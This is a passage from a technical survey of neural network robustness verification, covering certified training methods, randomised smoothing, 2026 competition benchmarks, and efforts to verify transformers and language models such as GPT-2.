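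In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give a starker example. They adversarially trained CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, it still classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. But α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images tested, the provable share could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be above a quarter.

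### Training against the interval bound

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong or only barely right. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins. If mᵢ is the margin against rival class i, then

L = log(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ))

For robustness, training should lower the largest loss anywhere in the ball, written L\*. Computing L\* is as hard as exact verification, so training methods approximate it. An attack finds one bad input, whose loss L_adv can't exceed L\*. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound m̲ᵢ on each margin, and putting these bounds into the formula gives a loss that can't be below L\*:

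L_IBP = log(1 + Σᵢ e^(−m̲ᵢ)), so L_adv ≤ L\* ≤ L_IBP

In the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the smallest margin is 0.5, so L\* is 0.47. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −1.5, so L_IBP is 1.70.

Lowering L_IBP pushes the weights towards values for which IBP can prove robustness. In this network, IBP's upper bound on the score of B is the sum of the absolute values of the four first-layer weights, which is 4. If training multiplied each of these weights by 0.6, the bound would fall to 2.4 and IBP could prove robustness. But the true maximum of B would also fall, from 2 to 1.2, although robustness only requires it to stay below 2.5. The network would be less sensitive to its inputs than it needs to be. In image classifiers, the same pressure lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

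Training on L_IBP from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues gradually raised the radius from zero and shifted from the ordinary loss to L_IBP. Later researchers shortened this schedule and dropped the gradual change of loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that plain IBP training achieved its best results only with the gradual change of loss.

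Networks trained on tighter bounds usually turn out worse. Melis and colleagues cite an earlier explanation, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The bound used in training doesn't restrict the choice of verifier, so a user can train with intervals and then verify the finished network with α,β-CROWN.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Most recent methods combine the two losses. The simplest is MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define with a weight w between 0 and 1:

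L_MTL-IBP = (1 − w) L_adv + w L_IBP

Setting w to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP training. In the two-neuron example, if the attack finds the worst input, w = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.60, much closer to the true 0.47 than IBP's 1.70. But De Palma, Bunel and colleagues found that a closer approximation of L\* doesn't necessarily produce a better network. The mixture can also fall below L\*, so it isn't a sound bound. This doesn't affect the final guarantee, which comes from verifying the finished network.

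A small w preserves more clean accuracy but makes the network harder to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos list results for two of the original MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of the test images and complete verification certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. The case splitting used in complete verification added about 12 percentage points at the small radius and less than one at the large radius.

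Other methods change one part of the mixture. SABR finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it. The CORA team developed set-based training, which propagates zonotopes through the network. The team's competition benchmark contains nine networks with the same fully connected design, one for each combination of three datasets and three training methods (ordinary, IBP and set-based). The published scores combine all nine, so they don't show which training method made proofs easiest.

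Melis and colleagues use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Their method, AD-CERT, starts from an adversarially trained teacher and gives the student this loss:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − w) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + w L_IBP

P is a network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's. The student is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities the teacher gives the original. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows, so training keeps pushing the margin up. With a teacher that gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, the student has a finite target margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the training problem smoother.

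### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

Three measures of robustness on the same test set always fall in the same order, provided the verifier is sound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A sound verifier certifies only images on which the network really is robust, and those images withstand every attack. The true figure is usually unknown, but it must lie between the other two. Melis and colleagues' results show how much certified training narrows that range:

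| Test | Teacher, clean | Teacher, under attack | Student, clean | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%. The teacher's could be anything from close to zero to 72.41%, so the teacher may be more robust, but nobody can prove it. On MNIST, the student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is certainly more robust on these images. The loss in clean accuracy ranges from less than one percentage point on MNIST to almost 20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

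### Six networks from the 2026 competition

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six networks behind the 2026 benchmark of 60 selected instances, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per test image. The first four columns below come from Ladner and colleagues. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. If every query that didn't time out was settled, this sum is the highest true robust accuracy the network could have.

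| Test | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
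| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. The radius affects the results far more than the network's width does. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the standard CNN-7's clean accuracy by about 26 points and its certified accuracy by almost half.

At 2/255, the wide network has higher clean accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. Its extra neurons probably help it classify more images correctly. But a network with more neurons usually has more unstable ones, and each bound takes longer to compute, so fewer proofs finish in time. These timeouts account for the whole gap in certified accuracy. Subtracting certified accuracy and the timeout rate from clean accuracy gives the share of images that the network classified correctly but α,β-CROWN showed not to be robust, which is 10.92% for the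 standard network and 10.76% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, though differences in the training settings could also have contributed to these results.

At 8/255, the two networks have almost the same number of timeouts, so width alone doesn't make a network hard to verify. Training for a large radius probably has to tighten the bounds so much that the search has few images left to decide. This would fit the small gain from complete verification at that radius.

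The benchmark has ten randomly drawn images for each network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three on which it timed out. The competition allowed an average of six minutes for each of the 60 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 38, the most of any tool, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. PyRAT found ten counterexamples but only six proofs, and SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. Verification fails less often on such networks than these results suggest, because Kaulen deliberately chose hard images. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 instances open but settled 95% of the queries on the full set.

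Long time limits matter less for comparing training methods than for certifying a particular image. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the same networks still offered the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify rather than rely on longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

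### How far certified accuracy has come

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in their comparison. Two other results from 2026 are higher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the competition's CNN-7 reached 66.04%, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT, and had better clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reached 30.67% by tuning MTL-IBP's settings automatically.

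The next table shows the highest certified accuracy for a ReLU network in these three works alongside the highest accuracy under attack that Melis and colleagues measured for a CNN-7.

| Test | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% (competition) | 83.54% | 73.62% | 88.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% (AD-CERT) | 53.69% | 42.48% | 78.95% |
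| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% (tuned MTL-IBP) | 39.75% | 33.16% | 46.78% |

The difference in robustness is at most about 8 percentage points, because accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. At 8/255, the loss of clean accuracy is the bigger problem, because the certified network misclassifies 25 more of every 100 unperturbed images.

The attack figures are for small networks and aren't the best reported. Larger networks can widen the gap considerably. In 2023, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues cited 57.70% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, at radius 4/255. The best certified accuracy they knew of was 9.54%, on a lower-resolution version of ImageNet at only a quarter of that radius.

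Progress on certified accuracy has been uneven. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it has risen ten points from the 55.99% that well-tuned IBP training reached. At 8/255, IBP training reached 35.35% after Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned it, only half a point below AD-CERT, and newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reached a higher 40.39% at 8/255. But it certified only 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet, far behind the best ReLU networks.

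Small differences between methods may not be meaningful. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos repeated training with three random seeds and treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant. AD-CERT's average lead over earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is 0.37 points, which is within that margin. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings on the test set, though they followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat inflated.

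Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, using the same teacher and software for both. AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. But the original CC-DIST paper reports 64.60%, so most of the gap may come from a teacher and settings that suited AD-CERT better.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers guarantees for networks far too large for the verifiers described so far, because it runs the network without analysing its layers. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy image.

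Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. Let p_a be the probability of the most likely class and p_b that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p_b can't exceed 1 − p_a, a simpler and more cautious radius needs only p_a:

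R = σΦ⁻¹(p_a)

With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. The formula is exact when f separates two classes along a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance d from x, the noisy input stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), and the formula returns d.

Nobody can compute p_a exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical procedure for CIFAR-10. The procedure runs the network on 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the class, then on 10,000 more to find a lower limit on p_a that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the limit is only about 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 no image can have a certified radius above 0.80.

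Most classifiers do badly on noisy images. Training f on such images can help, as can placing a denoiser in front of it. The guarantee still holds with a denoiser, because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The denoiser can still estimate the noise wrongly and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, so Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on the noise that causes the most damaging errors.

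ImageNet results often come from small samples because each image requires so many runs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 250 images, each from a different class. With a sample that small, the standard error of a certified accuracy can be about three percentage points.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a user has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for each prediction. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because p_a is an estimate. If the estimate is valid, the guarantee covers every input within the radius, including those an attacker would choose, unlike the guarantee from NNV's probabilistic mode.

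An ℓ2 radius also can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ radii used elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 55ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 1.15/255, although it allows much larger changes to a few pixels. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every pixel to change by less than a third of one brightness level.

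## Transformers, very large networks and other architectures

Unlike randomised smoothing, verifiers that analyse a network's layers need a bounding rule for every operation, and the tightness of those rules can matter more than the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN's results on three image benchmarks in the 2026 competition show how poorly size alone predicts difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Open |
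|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Why attention is hard to bound

The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain attention layers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and square patches in an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer then lets each token draw on the others:

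1. Affine layers turn each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. To score token j for token i, the layer multiplies the matching entries of i's query and j's key, adds the results, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists.
3. The softmax function turns token i's scores a₁, a₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1: wⱼ = e^(aⱼ) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + …).
4. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

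An affine layer multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed numbers. In attention, changing the image changes both the queries and the keys, so step 2 multiplies two uncertain quantities, as does step 4.

Suppose one query entry is q = 2 + x and the matching key entry is k = 2 − x, where x ranges over [−1, 1]. Both entries lie in [1, 3], so interval arithmetic puts their product between 1 and 9. The true product is 4 − x², which stays between 3 and 4.

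Tighter bounds come from multiplying two quantities that are never negative. Since q and k are both at least 1,

(q − 1)(k − 1) ≥ 0, so qk ≥ q + k − 1 = 3

Since neither exceeds 3, the same step gives two upper bounds:

(q − 1)(3 − k) ≥ 0, so qk ≤ 3q + k − 3 = 5 + 2x

(3 − q)(k − 1) ≥ 0, so qk ≤ q + 3k − 3 = 5 − 2x

Each upper bound alone allows a product as high as 7, but their average is 5 for every x, so linear bounds narrow the range from [1, 9] to [3, 5]. Splitting at x = 0 removes the remaining error. When x is between 0 and 1, q lies in [2, 3] and k in [1, 2], and the same construction gives qk ≤ 2q + 2k − 4 = 4. The other half gives the same limit. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that branches on curved functions and products, can make splits like this.

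*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the product as a polynomial, by extending zonotopes so that their factors can be multiplied. In the example, this keeps 4 − x² exactly, and because x² lies between 0 and 1, the range [3, 4] follows without a split. But multiplying two sets with 100 terms each produces 10,000 terms, so the method keeps the largest and merges the rest into a looser error bound.

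Softmax passes these errors on. Suppose, leaving out the division by √d, that qk is the score of one token and the only other token has a fixed score of 3. The weight of the first token is then 1/(1 + e^(3 − qk)):

| Range used for the score | Resulting range for the weight |
|---|---|
| True range, [3, 4] | 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Linear bounds, [3, 5] | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Intervals, [1, 9] | 0.12 to 0.998 |

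A verifier can lose more precision if it doesn't enforce that the weights add up to 1. With linear bounds, the first weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88 and the second between 0.12 and 0.50. If both tokens have the value 1, the true output is always 1, but treating the weights as independent gives a range of 0.62 to 1.38. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by storing the condition on the sum as a constraint on the set.

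Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides each token's numbers by their own standard deviation, an uncertain quantity. For a token with only two numbers, layer normalisation turns (0.1, −0.1) into almost exactly (1, −1), and (−0.1, 0.1) into (−1, 1), so a small change to the input can reverse the output. Batch normalisation is much easier to verify because a trained network rescales by constants learned during training, which makes the operation affine.

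### The vision transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team made its two vision transformers easier to verify by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation and using few layers and attention heads. Both classify CIFAR-10 images, and the property is local robustness at radius 1/255. Ladner and colleagues give the details:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
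| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Radius used in adversarial training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval loss in training | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The benchmark has 100 images per network and a limit of 100 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN completed 123 proofs, the most of any tool except ACT. The discussion of wrong answers below covers ACT's count.

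The team had already discarded images that a basic version of CROWN could prove robust, so all 123 proofs needed something more, such as better slopes or splitting. This filtering also means that 123 out of 200 isn't a certified accuracy. The 77 open instances are probably a mixture of robust images whose bounds were too loose to prove it and images with adversarial examples that PGD missed.

These networks are also much less accurate than the best CIFAR-10 classifiers and have far fewer layers than most transformers in use. The results show that verifiers can handle attention, but don't establish that they would work on transformers used in practice.

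### VGG-16, a large network with manageable properties

VGG-16, a convolutional network for classifying ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the larger vision transformer. The competition includes 18 properties to check on it, with a total time limit of six hours, or an average of 20 minutes each.

The properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A VGG-16 image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values, though Ladner and colleagues call the values themselves pixels. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, randomly chose the images and the pixels to change.

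A property that allows only one pixel to change is far easier to verify than one would expect from the size of the network. Each neuron in VGG-16's first layer takes its input from a patch of three by three pixels, so changing one pixel affects only nine of the 50,176 positions in that layer. Neurons at the other positions keep a fixed value and need no relaxation. The affected area grows in later layers, but the input set still has at most three dimensions.

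At least one of the proofs covers changes to the whole image, so VGG-16's size doesn't rule out proofs of that kind either. Their difficulty depends on the radius, since a small enough ball leaves almost every neuron stable. The 18 proofs are therefore good evidence that current tools can process a network this large, but weak evidence that they could certify it at the radii used for CIFAR-10.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. VGG-16's weights take about 0.55 gigabytes when each number uses four bytes, but CROWN also stores coefficients that relate neurons to inputs. For 10,000 neurons and 150,528 inputs, the full table takes 6 gigabytes, a quarter of the memory on the competition's graphics card. A verifier can use less memory by handling fewer neurons at a time, but this takes longer.

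*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) addresses this limit by spreading the work over several graphics cards. It adapts two techniques from the training of large models to α,β-CROWN and its bounding library. One divides the calculations within a layer between cards, and the other stores a share of the weights on each card and collects a layer's weights when computing that layer. This makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

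### Binarised traffic-sign networks

The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller than VGG-16, yet no tool in the competition proved any of their 45 instances. They are binarised, so most of their weights and the outputs of many neurons can only be −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy in a car's computer. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained them to recognise 43 kinds of German road sign.

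A binarised neuron outputs the sign of its input, a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Any straight upper bound must reach 1 at zero, but the output just below zero is −1, so the error there is close to 2 however narrow the input range around zero is. A ReLU's relaxation, by contrast, gets tighter as its input range shrinks. On [−0.01, 0.01], the upper line is never more than 0.005 above the ReLU.

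Splitting still works in principle, because a neuron's output is constant once the verifier fixes the sign of its input. But every undecided neuron contributes its full range of outputs, so early bounds rarely let the search skip any cases.

The radii are also large. The benchmark uses 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness levels out of 255, while the largest CIFAR-10 radius in common use is 8. Many of the properties are therefore false, as α,β-CROWN's 36 counterexamples confirm. Finding counterexamples takes care because the sign function is flat on both sides of its jump and gives PGD no gradient to follow, so attack programs usually substitute the gradient of a smoother function. Differences in how tools do this may partly explain why Vibecheck found fewer.

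### A simplified object detector

An object detector reports where objects are as well as what they are, so "the same answer" needs a new definition. The α,β-CROWN team's benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, with a much smaller network in place of its main part. This version divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a 13-by-13 grid of cells. For each cell it proposes five boxes, 845 in total, each with a position, a confidence score and class scores.

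The property holds for an object detector if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the original object with a confidence above a set threshold. The detector therefore fails only if every box fails on the same changed image, whereas a classifier fails if any one rival class scores higher than the correct one. A verifier can prove the property by showing that one particular box succeeds for every permitted change. If different boxes succeed for different changes, the verifier can still prove the property, but it usually has to split the problem.

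The best result in 2026 was 66 of the 72 instances. The team had made verification easier by training the network adversarially and adding a penalty that keeps its weights small. The property is also weaker than a user might assume. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property requires a box with the right class but allows the box to move any distance and the network to detect objects that aren't there.

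### Recurrent, graph and video networks

Tumlin and colleagues describe the third version of NNV, which handles more kinds of input than most verifiers. Its star sets have the same form for every kind of input, and only the type of object at the centre changes.

| Network | What can vary | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent | A sequence, whose length can also vary within limits | The property holds for every permitted sequence and length |
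| Graph | The features of nodes and of the links between them | The outputs meet the property for all permitted features |
| Video | The pixels of every frame | The network gives every permitted video the same label |

The difficulty of verifying a video classifier depends largely on the number of directions in which the video can vary. Brightening or darkening all the frames together takes one direction, while changing every pixel independently in a greyscale clip of 16 frames with 32 by 32 pixels takes 16,384. NNV supports the three-dimensional convolutions that video classifiers use, which combine neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. The sets of inputs it uses for video can also represent three-dimensional medical scans.

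Graph networks process objects connected by links, such as the stations and lines of an electricity grid. In each layer, a node combines its neighbours' features, usually through a weighted sum. That step is affine, so star sets handle it exactly. Tumlin and colleagues tested three graph designs on a standard grid with 24 nodes. They measured the share of nodes whose predicted voltage they could verify as the permitted change grew. The links stay fixed, so the proofs don't cover the failure of a power line.

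Tumlin and colleagues say these tests are meant to show that the methods are feasible, not how far they scale. For most of the new network types, there is no other tool to compare NNV with.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and update an internal state with the same layer at each step, so a small loss of precision in the bounds can grow at every step. Suppose the state has two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't enlarge the set of possible states, but interval bounds enclose the rotated square in an upright box 1.41 times as wide as the original, and the next step rotates that box. After ten steps, the box is 32 times too wide. A zonotope can represent the rotated square exactly, so it avoids this error.

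*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports the same contrast in a trained network. The paper measures the certified radius, which is how much an early character can change before the verifier loses its guarantee about a much later output. For a character-level language model built as a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, interval bounds gave a certified radius of zero once the character and the output were 128 characters apart. Zonotopes still gave radii between 0.042 and 0.115 at 1,024 characters apart, but took 135 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for intervals.

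That result came from only six samples, and it didn't hold for a GRU that classifies the sentiment of whole documents. With the same limit on the zonotopes' size, the typical certified radius for a word 1,024 words away was less than one ten-thousandth of the radius for an adjacent word. With a limit eight times as high, the radius at that distance was at least a tenth of the adjacent radius on 76% of 49 documents. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the task and the number of directions in which a word could change, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause of the different results.

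### From text classifiers to language models

Research on verifying transformers began with text. In 2020, Shi and colleagues published an early verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It bounded the output of text classifiers with up to three layers when the numbers representing one or two words could change.

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a ball around that embedding plays the role of the ball around an image. Unlike pixels, embeddings don't vary smoothly in practice, because a user can't type anything between one word and another. A ball is therefore useful only if it contains the embeddings of other words. Alternatively, a designer can build the set from those words directly. A ball also keeps the number of words fixed, so it covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only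 Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) offers another route to certified robustness by proving that the simplest kind of text-generating transformer is equivalent to a recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues moved from small classifiers to the language model GPT-2, whose small version has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Some of their guarantees concern individual attention heads, the units that run the attention calculation in parallel. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to a previous occurrence of the same word. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's most-attended token stays the same when every embedding entry can change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on one sentence for the other. At 0.002, they could not prove this for either head on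 any sentence.

The results for several layers, and for the model's output, are weaker than proofs. The method approximates many layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the error. A guaranteed limit exists, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times larger than the error Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling. They therefore use the sampled estimate, multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling, like an attack, can miss the worst case.

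The radii are also very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a guarantee at that radius doesn't cover replacing even one word. It may still indicate how sensitive the model is to internal noise. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases, while 90.9% withstood sampling and attacks. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

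*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* verifies larger models one layer at a time. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff analysed five models, from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Researchers often explain a language model by training a second network to imitate one of its layers using features that people can interpret. Ladner and Althoff used CORA to bound the largest difference between the layer and its imitation over a set of similar inputs, which is a different property from robustness.

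For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that no entry of the imitation's output differs from the original by more than 1, which is about as much as rewording the input changes that layer's values. In later layers, both the proved limit and the largest difference that attacks found were higher, so loose bounds don't explain the growing mismatch. Training the imitation with CORA's set-based method cut the proved limit by about 90% at the layer they studied most closely. The median check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

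These proofs start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff collected the layer's actual inputs for a range of reworded sentences and built a set around them. That set may leave out values that other wordings would produce. They also proposed verifying the whole model block by block, which would in principle avoid this limitation. If each block's proved outputs fit inside the input set verified for the next block, the local proofs combine into one proof for the entire model.

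The verified input sets don't yet cover all the outputs of the preceding blocks. At one GPT-2 layer, the input set would have to be about five times larger. Enlarging it loosens the bounds on that block's outputs, so the next block must accept a larger set too. Retraining the blocks to have smaller output sets could help, but as with image classifiers, it might make the model less accurate.

Other researchers are designing shapes for these models. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

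### Whether proofs can reach frontier models

Companies don't usually publish parameter counts for the leading closed models, but some models with downloadable weights have about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and nearly 400 times as many as the Gemma model whose single layers Ladner and Althoff analysed. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, as VGG-16 shows, but larger language models also usually have more layers through which errors can accumulate, and users give them much longer inputs.

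*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier can't feasibly check a property on every possible text if it can only run the model and observe its answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, and in the worst case a sound verifier of this kind has to try a number proportional to that. The argument is correct, but it doesn't apply to verifiers that analyse the network's layers. For example, interval bounds cover every point in the ball around an image in one pass, even though the ball contains far more points than any tool could try. The paper concludes that verification needs input sets whose structure a tool can exploit.

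The paper also questions whether training can solve the problem by limiting how fast a model's outputs change. Such limits multiply from layer to layer, so the bound for the whole network becomes very pessimistic. They also prevent attention from switching sharply between tokens, and a model needs that sharp switching for tasks that follow exact rules. If that is right, making a language model easy to verify could remove some abilities people want from it.

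Researchers also disagree about what to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Its framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Its authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

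Andrew Dickson replied the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof can only be about a model of the world, and that the most serious dangers, such as those involving biology, are too complex to model accurately. Even a good model would need measurements that nobody can make in enough detail. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles soon.

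Local robustness largely avoids this objection because it concerns only the network's own calculations. Proving that a classifier gives the same label throughout a ball requires no world model. The objection still applies to whether the ball contains the disturbances that will really occur and whether a stable label keeps anyone safe, neither of which can be established by faster verification.

Robustness is even harder to specify for language models, because a text often has no single correct continuation. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be faults, but others may be reasonable, since even a synonym can change which continuation fits best. A property that requires the same prediction would then be false for a model that is behaving well. A proof about the next token also doesn't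 cover the rest of a long answer.

AI systems have since become useful for building verification tools, which weakens Dickson's doubt on that point. Vibecheck, largely written by an AI model, came second in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to help write proofs that the Lean proof checker then confirmed. These uses of AI make verifiers easier to write and their methods easier to check, but they don't supply an accurate model of biology or, by themselves, tighten the bounds on a given network.

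A more modest option, suggested in the proposal for the safeNLP benchmark, is to verify a small sentence classifier that screens the inputs to a larger language system. The benchmark's networks have about 4,000 parameters, well within the size current tools can handle. The proof then covers the classifier's decisions on the verified inputs, but not the behaviour of the larger system.

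## Properties checked beyond small changes to pixels

Several networks in the 2026 competition, including the safeNLP sentence classifier, have inputs that vary in ways people would recognise, such as a reworded sentence or a slight camera movement. An existing verifier can check such a change only if someone expresses it as a range for each of the network's inputs.

### Camera movements and sheared digits

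MetaRoom, a benchmark from Hanjiang Hu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, concerns robots that recognise objects indoors. They have a dense cloud of measured points for each scene, from which they can compute a camera's image at any position. They shift the camera slightly along one axis or turn it slightly about another, and record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Those limits form a box with 5,376 dimensions. The verifier must determine whether any image in the box gets a label other than the correct one of 20. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six.

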